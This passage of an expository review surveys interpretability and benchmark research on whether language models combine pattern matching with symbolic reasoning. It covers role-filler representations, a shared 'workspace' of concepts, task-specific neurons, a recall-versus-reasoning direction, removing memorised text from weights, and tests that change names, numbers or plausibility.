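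A *tensor product representation* solves this by multiplying each word's vector, the *filler*, with the vector for its role. If A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1), *moss drum* becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column contains the word in role A, and the second contains the word in role B. In *drum moss*, the columns swap. Li and Webb's small transformers would fit this simple case because they keep the two query words in separate subspaces at the last position.

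The role vectors can be less tidy. If A is (1, 1) and B is (1, −1), the matrix has rows (4, −2) and (3, 1), and neither word is visible in it. Multiplying the matrix by (½, ½) still gives (1, 2), which is *moss*. A network could therefore contain a perfectly regular structure that we wouldn't notice by looking at its numbers.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether trained networks contain structures like this. They assume that an internal vector has the form

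$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

where f and r are the vectors for fillers and roles, ⊗ is the multiplication above, and W and b turn the resulting matrix into a vector. They train a model of this form to imitate a network's internal vectors and then put the imitations in place of the originals. If the network's answers stay the same, the imitation contains what the rest of the network uses.

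The answers changed little, if at all, in small networks that manipulate lists, with or without attention, and in seven language models. The researchers studied one of these models, GPT-OSS-20b, most closely, on arithmetic, logic, code and language. They could also edit a structure. When they moved *clever* from the subject to the object of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

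A close imitation alone would be weak evidence, because the researchers propose the roles, and other formalisms can also represent structure in vectors. The most useful result is that the imitation generalised to new combinations. After training on sentences in which *scientist* was never the subject, the imitation still worked on sentences in which *scientist* was the subject. We would expect it to fail on these if the networks stored "scientist as subject" as a separate item. The networks therefore seem to combine words with roles systematically, which Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a network of weighted units could not guarantee.

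The method describes the vectors but not how the network produces them. The roles could come from literal matching or from an unrelated process. Separable roles and fillers would at least make it easier for the mechanisms to exchange information, since a later head could read a role without having to handle every word that might fill it.

### A workspace for intermediate results

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) make the broadest claim about shared representations in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They argue that Claude models keep a small set of representations that many parts of the network can read, and use them for flexible reasoning but not for routine processing. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss how the models compare with that theory in *Does Claude possess a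 conscious global workspace?*, but the evidence about how the models process information can be assessed separately.

To find these representations, the researchers measured how a small change to the stream at layer ℓ affects its final state at the same and all later positions, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

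Combined with the model's usual conversion to token scores, this gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the stream in a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later. The researchers call this the *Jacobian lens*. Unlike the logit lens, it allows for how representations change between layers. At any one time, only about 25 of these directions are clearly active, and they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the stream.

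The main intervention swaps two directions and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When the researchers replaced *spider* with *ant*, it answered 6. Over 50 two-step questions, swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the concept swap probably did not just insert the answer.

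The researchers also obtained a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, and split it into the part the lens captures and the remainder. The part the lens captures contained only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in 6 per cent when the researchers held the lens directions fixed. So most of the remainder's effect also passed through the part the lens captures.

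If a representation is shared, many different computations should be able to use it. The researchers replaced the model's representation of *France* with that of *China* in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the same swap gave the right new answer each time. Across 16 such operations on countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps worked, rising to 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap, and swaps of number words failed especially often. Models may represent those concepts differently, or the lens may miss their representations.

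The clearest evidence that routine processing can bypass this code comes from passages in Spanish. When the researchers replaced *Spanish* with *French* in the stream, the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar for eight passages. The swap must have left intact enough information about the language for the model to continue the text.

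Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active lens directions at every position. The strongest version of this ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but changed most predictions in ordinary text far less. Performance dropped sharply on translation, summarization and trivia questions, but barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification.

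This is evidence for a channel that some reasoning needs and much routine prediction doesn't, but the division between reasoning and prediction isn't clean. The researchers never removed a token that was among the intact model's ten most likely, because doing so could simply block the output, but this rule also partly protected ordinary prediction. Some predictions in ordinary text still changed, such as those that depended on the topic of a clinical paper. It is also hard to say in advance which tasks are routine. The researchers suggest that one could define a routine task as one that doesn't need these representations, but then the claim that routine tasks bypass them would be true by definition.

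The link to pattern matching is even less certain. In Claude, the lens gives meaningful results only from about 38 per cent of the way through the layers. In Llama3-8B, six of the eight previous-token heads and five of the ten induction heads that Song and colleagues selected are in the first third of the layers. If the two models are laid out similarly, much literal matching happens before the workspace begins. Its results could still enter the workspace later, or it could use a separate code throughout. Removing the lens directions while a model continues repeated random tokens would help distinguish these possibilities.

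The lens also represents the workspace as a collection of separate concepts. It can show that *spider*, *legs* and *eight* are present, but not how they are bound together, and Gurnee and colleagues think there may be further structure it can't detect. The swaps therefore show that later components use the value of an intermediate result, but not that the components share a code for roles. To show that, an experimenter would have to keep the same concepts in the workspace and swap only their roles.

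## Whether memory, language and reasoning use separate parts of the network

Circuit studies usually explain one task at a time, so they rarely show whether the components used for one task are also used for others. Surveys address this by locating the components behind many tasks and measuring how much they overlap. The most detailed survey finds that feed-forward neurons divide fairly clearly by subject, with some used mainly for language and others mainly for arithmetic or physical reasoning. But pattern matching and rule-like reasoning both occur in every subject, so this division may not separate them.

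### Neurons for 46 tasks

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models divide up their work as the human brain appears to. In people, largely different brain networks support language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other minds. The researchers tested six models on 46 tasks from these four domains. The models came from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families and had 24 to 123 billion parameters.

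Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For each neuron i, the researchers calculated

$$\mathrm{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\mathrm{original}} - z_i^{\mathrm{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

where z is the neuron's activation and ℒ is the gap between the logits of the two answers. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.8 on the original prompt and 0.3 on the alternative, and each unit of activation widens the gap by 2. Its attribution is then 0.5 × 2 = 1, which estimates how much the gap would shrink if an experimenter patched in the alternative activation. The method approximates activation patching for every neuron at once, since patching more than a million neurons one by one would take far too long.

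Han and colleagues measured attribution at the last token of the prompt and kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task, which is 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They defined the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain, which means that two such tasks share a little under a quarter of their top neurons. For tasks in different domains it averaged 3.0 per cent, which means that they share about 6 per cent. Two random sets of this size would overlap by only about 0.05 per cent, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than they would by chance.

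To test whether these neurons matter, the researchers took the top neurons for one task and disrupted them while the model worked on another. They replaced the neurons' activations with those from the second task's alternative prompts. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The table breaks this down by the domain that the neurons came from:

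| Domain | Tasks | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Maths, logic and code | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

These drops are large partly because the replacement activations push the model towards the wrong answer, which does more harm than removing information. When the researchers used average activations instead in Qwen2.5-32B, the drop within maths, logic and code shrank from 32.9 to 8.0 points, and the drop within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. The drops on other domains were still smaller, about 0.6 points. The division between domains therefore remains, but the model depends on these neurons less than the main figures suggest.

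The result also depends on how many neurons one counts. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across domains for the top 0.05 per cent of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5 per cent (14.1 against 10.2 per cent). Some of this decline is unavoidable, because larger sets from the same pool overlap more by chance. But it also suggests that only the most influential neurons are specialised, and that each task also relies on many much less specialised ones.

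### Whether the prompts alone explain the division

Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, which could produce overlap without shared computation. As a control, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. It answered both prompts correctly in 77 per cent of the language pairs but in only 3 to 9 per cent of the reasoning pairs, where guessing would give 25 per cent. It did worse than guessing because it usually gave the same answer to both prompts. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap across them, but most of the difference came from the language tasks. Without them, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was barely significant.

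This is good evidence that the prompts don't produce the finer division among kinds of reasoning in every network. It is weaker evidence that the division comes from reasoning, because attribution has little to measure when a model treats two prompts alike, and GPT-2 Small is also hundreds of times smaller than the other models. A better comparison would be a large model that responds to the difference between the prompts but often reasons incorrectly.

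The researchers also tried to recover the four domains from the meanings of the prompts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, grouping the tasks by shared neurons scored 0.78, while grouping them by the best measure of similar meaning scored 0.39. Shared meaning therefore explains at most part of the pattern.

### Subjects and mechanisms

The survey's main limitation for studying the link between pattern matching and symbolic reasoning is that it sorts tasks by subject. Its language tasks include completing "First, there was one *trult*. Now there are two", where the model has to copy an invented word and make it plural. Its maths, logic and code tasks include both looking up an item in a list and judging syllogisms. Tasks in the same domain may therefore need different mechanisms, and some may share a mechanism with tasks in another domain. None of the 46 tasks consists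 solely of continuing a repeated sequence, so the results can't show whether components that do this also take part in logic.

The prompt pairs are another problem. In three of the four logic tasks, both prompts contain the same premises and possible conclusions, but one asks which conclusion is right and the other asks which is wrong. A neuron that helps with the inference may be equally active in both cases, so its attribution would be close to zero. The method might instead pick out neurons that turn a conclusion the model has already reached into the answer the question asks for. Two of the physical reasoning tasks have the same weakness, since their prompts differ in a word such as *easier* or *harder*.

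The survey also counts only feed-forward neurons at the last token. Induction happens in attention heads, which it leaves out, and symbol abstraction heads write at earlier positions, so much of the matching may be over by the last token. Nikankin and colleagues found that many of the neurons that matter for arithmetic at the last token promote numbers in a certain range, so arithmetic tasks might share such neurons just because their answers are numbers.

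### Circuits for grammar and for reasoning

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) included attention heads in their analysis and found a less clear division. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* compares ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, test *formal* competence, which covers grammar, word forms and word meanings. The other five test *functional* competence, which is using language to recall facts and reason. They include the sentence about *John* and *Mary* and tracking which object is in which box.

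For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connections between components, that preserved at least 85 per cent of the model's performance. The median overlap was 15 per cent between two formal tasks, and 11 per cent between two functional tasks or between a formal and a functional task. So the formal tasks didn't share a language network of their own. Every circuit included all the feed-forward layers, and most of the connections common to all the circuits ran between these layers. When the researchers left out the common connections, the median overlap fell only from 11 to 10 per cent.

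Hanna and colleagues also tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task, again measuring faithfulness, where 1 matches the whole model. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones. Between the two kinds of task, it was 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which kind the circuit came from. Most circuits therefore performed poorly on other tasks. Faithfulness was still higher within each kind of task than between kinds, and this difference was clearer when the researchers built the circuits from whole components or single neurons. They consider this test informative because it gives more weight to the parts that matter most for a task.

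Set size may help explain why overlap between formal tasks was low here, while in the survey of 46 tasks, language tasks shared ten times as many neurons with one another as with other tasks. Han and colleagues compared the most influential 0.1 per cent of neurons, while Hanna and colleagues compared circuits large enough to do most of the task. In the survey, too, the division faded as the sets grew. The models also differed in size, which may also contribute to the difference.

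One of Hanna and colleagues' additional tasks, *Echo*, comes closer to pattern matching. The model sees two solved examples, then four random tokens and a colon, and must repeat the fourth token. As in an ABB problem, a literal induction head would match on the separator and copy the wrong token, so the model has to infer the rule "repeat the last token". The Echo circuit overlapped slightly more with the circuits for tasks about *John* and *Mary*, objects in boxes and the colours of objects than with most others. This is weak evidence that copying arbitrary tokens shares parts with keeping track of entities, especially since the overlap was also somewhat higher with naming a category, such as *flower* for roses, which doesn't require tracking anything.

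Researchers also look for specialised neurons by comparing how active they are on different inputs, as neuroscientists do with brain regions. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues selected the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences and lists of non-words. Setting these neurons to zero damaged the models' language performance. According to Han and colleagues, the approach gave mixed results for reasoning. Hanna and colleagues doubt the language result too, because the method tends to select neurons with unusually large activations, up to 20 times those of others in the same layer. Removing such neurons can damage a model whatever their function.

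AlKhamissi and others later applied the approach to a model whose units lie on a simulated sheet of brain tissue, in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026). The units selected for language responded much more strongly to sentences than to non-words, with a difference of 1.39 on a scale that allows for random variation. The units selected for reasoning were less selective, with differences of 0.54 for demanding mathematics and 0.15 for reasoning about other minds. Han and colleagues note that the study did not test how much the sets of units overlap or whether the model needs them.

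### How separate neurons can coexist with shared heads

Attention heads seem to be less tied to particular tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the *John* and *Mary* circuit in GPT-2 Medium with the circuit for reading a list of coloured objects and naming the colour of one. The two circuits shared about 78 per cent of their attention heads and worked in largely the same way. Both tasks involve selecting one of several candidates in the prompt, so the heads seem to specialise in an operation rather than a subject.

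Hanna and colleagues compared the connections behind these two tasks and the one with boxes, and found an average overlap of only 27 per cent. The two studies used different models and counted different things. Two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them to different components, so their heads can overlap a lot while their connections overlap little.

A model may use the same attention heads in two tasks without doing the same reasoning in both. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) finds that heads chosen using symbolic problems also have some effect when the problems are written in ordinary language. Both versions require a yes or no answer, so the shared heads might combine the evidence or only prepare the answer. The paper cautions against assuming that heads will, or won't, be reused in a new setting.

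A difference between heads and neurons would make sense given what they do. Mistral-Small, the smallest model in the survey by Han and colleagues, has about 1.3 million feed-forward neurons but only 1,280 attention heads. One head might bring *France* to the end of both "The capital of France is" and "The main language of France is", and different neurons might then promote *Paris* in the first and *French* in the second. If we compared only the neurons, the model would seem to use two mechanisms, even though it finds the country the same way both times.

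Separate neurons can also write in the same direction of the residual stream. For example, in a stream with just two dimensions, neuron p might add (1, 1) and neuron q might add (1, −1). If one task uses only p and another only q, they share no neurons, but both add 1 along the first dimension. A later head that reads only that dimension gets the same input from both. Two tasks can also share every neuron and still write in separate directions. If both tasks use p and q, but q's activation is positive in one and negative in the other, the totals are (2, 0) and (0, 2).

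Low overlap among neurons is therefore compatible with both the shared subspace that Song and colleagues propose for matching heads and the workspace that Gurnee and colleagues describe in Claude.

### A direction between recall and reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in the stream that separates recalling from reasoning. They used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from four families. Their reasoning questions included school mathematics, and their recall questions asked for facts. For the mixed benchmark MMLU-Pro, they had GPT-4o rate how much reasoning each question needs. They then subtracted the average state h at the last token of the recall questions from the average for the reasoning questions:

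$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{reasoning}}[h] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{recall}}[h]$$

GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning a question needed correlated with how far the question's state lay along this direction, at 0.84 in Llama3-8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B. Programming questions, which arguably need both recall and reasoning, fell near the middle.

To test whether the direction affects the answers, the researchers added a multiple of r to the states in one layer:

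$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha r$$

A positive α shifts the model towards reasoning and a negative α towards recall. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after a shift towards whichever the questions needed:

| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | School maths (GSM8K) | MMLU-Pro, recall | Facts (PopQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 |
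| Gemma2-9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 |

The gains were mostly large on MMLU-Pro and small elsewhere. They may overstate how often a model uses the wrong approach by itself, because the researchers chose the sign of α for each set of questions and tuned its size on separate examples. In effect, they told the model what kind of question to expect. A shift that made the model better at recall questions also made it worse at mathematics.

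In one example, Llama3-8B was asked how fast a sound wave travels when its frequency is quadrupled. It reasoned that the speed would fall to a quarter of the original. When its internal state was shifted towards recall, it correctly answered that the speed stays the same. Shifts of this kind corrected 21 per cent of the 184 wrong answers on which Llama3-8B's internal state disagreed with GPT-4o's rating. This figure is hard to interpret without a comparison to random shifts, since changing wrong answers can only raise the score.

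Results on mathematics problems with changed numbers are more informative. Shifting the models away from reasoning reduced their accuracy on these variants more than on the originals, and a small shift slightly improved accuracy on the originals. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen some of the original problems in training and partly recalled the answers. These results fit the view that the direction affects how much a model relies on stored answers.

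Recall and reasoning could share components even if a single direction separates recall questions from reasoning questions. The direction might switch between two sets of components, or it might change how one set weighs stored facts against the details of the question. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that a single direction can separate the two kinds of question, but asks whether that direction stays the same after further training. Recall from the weights also differs from copying from the prompt, and nobody appears to have measured where repeated random tokens or ABA problems fall along this direction.

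### Removing memorised text from the weights

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate memory from general abilities by editing a model's weights. *Loss curvature* is how sharply the prediction error rises as the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised text, the error rises sharply in some directions, because the model needs precise weights to reproduce the text. But these directions differ from text to text, so they look flat when averaged over many texts. The directions behind a general skill matter for many texts, so they remain curved on average.

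The researchers estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens. They then split each weight matrix W into simple components:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad \Pi_{ij} = \lambda_i \mu_j$$

Each component responds to input along the direction v and writes along the direction u, with strength C. Its estimated curvature Π is the product of μ, which measures how strong the inputs typically are along v, and λ, which measures how sensitive the prediction error is to changes along u. In three late feed-forward layers of OLMo-2 7B, the researchers kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and removed the rest.

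The unedited model could continue 99.9 per cent of a set of memorised training passages word for word, and the edited one only 3.4 per cent. For famous quotations, the figure fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. The edit affected other abilities very unevenly:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74 |
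| Recalling facts | 74–86 |
| Finding facts in a passage in the prompt | 93–99 |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |

The damage to arithmetic was unintended and sometimes very specific. In one word problem, the edited model followed the same steps as the original model and correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Factual recall of common facts, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, while accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 per cent. The edited model was also somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

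Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic relies on narrow, specialised directions even when the model hasn't memorised the sum. This would fit the collection of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found. But Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that a precise general method could also have low curvature if few texts require it. Curvature may also not be essential to the separation. When they removed parts of the weights using a standard decomposition that ignores curvature, the model forgot roughly as much memorised text as it did with the curvature-based method, with a similar loss on ordinary text.

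Scores above 100 per cent for logic don't necessarily mean better reasoning. In an example that the researchers present as an improvement, the edited model correctly evaluates "False or not (True) and False" as false. But it still gets one part of the expression wrong, and reaches the right answer only because it also replaces an "or" with an "and".

The edit separates what the model has stored from what it can do with a prompt, but it doesn't separate pattern matching from reasoning. Finding a fact in a passage, which is closer to pattern matching, survived about as well as logic. Both may have survived because they depend mainly on attention, as the logic circuit in Gemma-2-9B does, and the edit didn't change the weights of any attention head.

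## Behaviour when content changes and when steps are written out

One way to separate what a model has memorised from what it can work out is to change a problem's content. This is simpler than editing the model's weights, and it also works when the weights aren't public. For example, "Ann has 4 pens and buys 3 more" could become the same problem about Farid and 17 lemons. The new names and numbers should make no difference to a purely symbolic solver, but a solver that matches each problem with ones it has seen should fail more often as the content becomes less familiar.

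### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, ran the best-known test of this kind. They turned 100 questions from the GSM8K benchmark into templates and filled each template with 50 sets of names and numbers. In harder versions, they added two clauses that matter for the answer, or a statement that doesn't. They tested 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier, which wrote out their steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of them:

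| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers hurt performance more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

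The irrelevant statements reduced accuracy the most. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The researchers suspect the models had learned from similar problems in which such a remark called for subtraction. People used to school problems might also expect every number to matter, so this test is less clean than changing names.

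Some models did no better when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant statement. The examples helped certain weaker models a lot, perhaps because these models copied the examples' steps, none of which used the irrelevant statement. If so, pattern matching made those models more robust.

The evidence for the basic effect, the drop with new names and numbers, is weaker than it first seemed. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the 100 original questions as exact, although a different 100 questions would have given a different score. They concede that under a test that allows for this, their results would not be statistically significant. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models. They modelled the probability p of a correct answer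 to a version of question q as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = u_q + \beta v + \delta\gamma, \qquad \gamma = \sum_n \log_{10} n$$

where u allows each question its own difficulty, and v is 0 for the original and 1 for a new version. The last term, γ, adds up the logarithms of the numbers in the text (the researchers also centred it on its average). For example, 44 and 58 give about 3.4, while 440 and 580 give about 5.4.

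Without the last term, the new versions made a significant difference for only 8 of the 20 models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and once the researchers allowed for this, the difference was no longer significant for four of the eight. A non-significant result doesn't show that a model is unaffected, since 100 original questions are too few to detect a small drop.

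Długosz and colleagues also changed the worked examples in the prompt to find out why the eight models did worse. Phi-2's drop in performance disappeared when it wrote code and left the calculation to the computer, which suggests that its problem was arithmetic. Gemma-2b's drop disappeared when the examples first listed all the given quantities, so it may have had trouble tracking which value belonged to what. Only gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B seemed to rely mainly on learned patterns. The researchers point out that these diagnoses are based only on the models' behaviour. They also tested no proprietary or more recent models.

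### Later models and harder problems

Tests from 2025 and 2026 use harder problems, and the best models still don't pass all of them. *VAR-MATH* (2025) varies the numbers in competition problems. Under its strict score, a model gets credit for a problem only if it solves every version. On a set of problems from 2023, Qwen2.5-MATH-7B fell from 36.9 per cent on the originals to 2.0 under the strict score, and Skywork-OR1-Math-7B fell from 73.9 to 57.0. But any unreliable solver does badly under this score. A model with an independent 90 per cent chance of solving each version would solve all five only 59 per cent of the time. Under a looser score that gives credit for each version separately, Skywork lost less than two points, while Qwen still fell to 22.7, so of the two, only Qwen clearly did worse with the new numbers. The largest models were more robust, but their scores also fell.

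In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) use different versions of olympiad problems, such as a geometry problem with varying triangle side lengths. They report that some versions systematically mislead leading models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini-Pro. They look for versions that cause failures, so their results don't estimate how often an ordinary change of numbers would cause one.

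*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) does the reverse, keeping the familiar wording of a puzzle but changing its constraints, usually so that the answer becomes trivial. Of the 11 models tested, the best were almost perfect on the original puzzles but did much worse on the altered ones. Many errors came from recalling the solution to the original puzzle. This is more direct evidence of matching than a drop in accuracy when only the numbers change, because the wrong answer shows what the model matched. Prompting the models to reason in a structured way helped, but did not remove the gap.

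*Faith and Fate* (2023) represents a multiplication problem as a graph of partial results. To multiply 43 by 27, for example, a model might need 43 × 7 = 301 and 43 × 20 = 860. The partial calculations behind correct answers appeared in the training data more often than those behind wrong answers. *Faith and Fate* interprets this as a sign of pattern matching, but a model that had learned a general but unreliable procedure might also do better on the calculations it had practised most.

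Later models multiply much better. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most of the models tested solve over 90 per cent of three-digit multiplication problems without writing any steps. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so the models are unlikely to have memorised every product. They could still be combining many heuristics, as Nikankin and colleagues found in smaller models. Even the leading models cannot multiply five-digit numbers without writing steps.

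Errors also depend on the structure of the calculation. In *Close enough?* (2026), a model with 2 billion parameters made more mistakes on calculations with more carries. This pattern could come from a general procedure that sometimes loses a carry, or from separate heuristics that estimate the size of the answer and its last digit.

### Plausible and implausible conclusions

A change of content can also make a conclusion more or less believable. "All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers" is invalid, but the conclusion is true. Replacing *roses* with *dogs* keeps the same form but makes the conclusion false, so the mistake is obvious. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports that both models and people were more accurate on such problems when the content supported the correct inference.

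*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews later studies, which found the same bias in multiple-choice syllogisms and in other kinds of logical inference. The problem was current enough in 2026 for a shared task in which research teams judged 960 syllogisms, balanced between believable and unbelievable ones. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the scoring rule:

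$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + \text{CE})}$$

The content effect (CE) measures how much believability influences a system's judgements. At a CE of 1, the score is already only 59 per cent of the accuracy. FregeLogic's system combines a neural network with formal verification, so it could avoid content effects entirely without providing any evidence about reasoning inside the network.

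People who show content effects can still follow logical rules, so a model's content effects don't prove that it lacks them. In GPT-2 Medium's syllogism circuit, attention heads that carry world knowledge compete with heads that treat all letters alike.

Most results of content-change tests have at least two explanations:

| Result | With a symbolic mechanism | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| New names make no difference | The mechanism works on roles | Induction heads can copy any name |
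| Larger numbers cause errors | The model chooses the right operations but calculates badly | The model knows no similar solved problem |
| The model accepts a plausible but invalid conclusion | Other heads outweigh the mechanism | The model judges only plausibility |

Success on new numbers is also hard to interpret because a model trained on so much text may have seen similar problems. Štefánik and colleagues therefore ask entrants in their competition to predict, partly from a model's internal states, whether the model will still answer a problem correctly after the problem is changed. Guessing would be right half the time. In trials with an 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier using the internal states was right 58 per cent of the time, and one using the model's uncertainty while it wrote its solution was right 69 per cent. Both figures varied by 7 to 10 points between test samples,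 so the first is barely better than guessing. The final results are due in December 2026.

### The written page as a bridge

Writing out the steps makes each prediction easier, because the model can find earlier results in the text. Suppose the problem is *Pens cost 3 dollars. Ann buys 4 pens. Ben buys twice as many as Ann. How much does Ben pay?* The model might write:

| Step | What the model can find in the text | What it has to supply |
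|---|---|---|
| Ann buys 4 pens. | "Ann buys 4" in the problem | nothing |
| Ben buys 2 × 4 = 8 pens. | 4 in the previous step, and "twice" in the problem | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Ben pays 8 × 3 = 24 dollars. | 8 in the previous step, and 3 in the problem | 8 × 3 = 24 |

The number of pens Ben buys is a variable here. The model works out its value once, writes it next to Ben's name, and can retrieve it in the next step by matching on *Ben*. The text therefore stores both the intermediate result and its binding to Ben. Heads that only match and copy can contribute to a multi-step calculation, and the same heads can serve every step, as in the two-head model that solves chains of implications.

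*Why think step by step?* (2023) proposes that written reasoning helps when training data is *local*, meaning closely related things occur together and distantly related things rarely do. Many texts mention France and Paris together, and many mention Paris and its weather, but few may link France directly to its capital's weather. A model can then learn to predict each short step well, even if it has seldom seen the first and last items together.

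Each written step still has to be small enough for the model to do. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) trained a six-layer model with about 10.6 million parameters to multiply by writing out partial products. For 983 × 43, these are 36,000, 3,200, 120, 2,700, 240 and 9. The model generally got such products right, but it had to add as many as nine of them in one step, and it scored zero on complete multi-digit problems. The paper concludes that the sum was too much for six layers. The model could add two numbers almost perfectly, so one could test this explanation by having it write a running total after each addition.

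Matching and copying don't explain how the model comes to work out Ben's pens before his bill, or how it turns *twice* into a multiplication. Chang and colleagues found that written steps only partly help when one token affects the answer in two ways.

### Heads that use earlier steps

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (*Iteration Head*, 2024) trained transformers to write out repeated steps and found attention heks that specialise in this, which they call iteration heads. In an example from *Opening the Black Box*, such a head attends to "Step 4" when the model is about to write "Step 5". The head finds the last step in the text much as an induction head finds an earlier token, but the model must then change that step instead of copying it. Cabannes and colleagues also measured how well the skill transfers between tasks. Transfer matters because a head that serves several tasks is closer to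 a general procedure than one tied to a single kind of content.

A pretrained model can get its answer from sources other than the steps it writes. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 7B problems about invented categories that require combining statements such as "every blick is a dax" and "every dax is red". They found several parallel pathways, some taking the answer from the question and others from the written steps. This is another case of different pathways promoting the same token, so a correct answer doesn't show which one was decisive.

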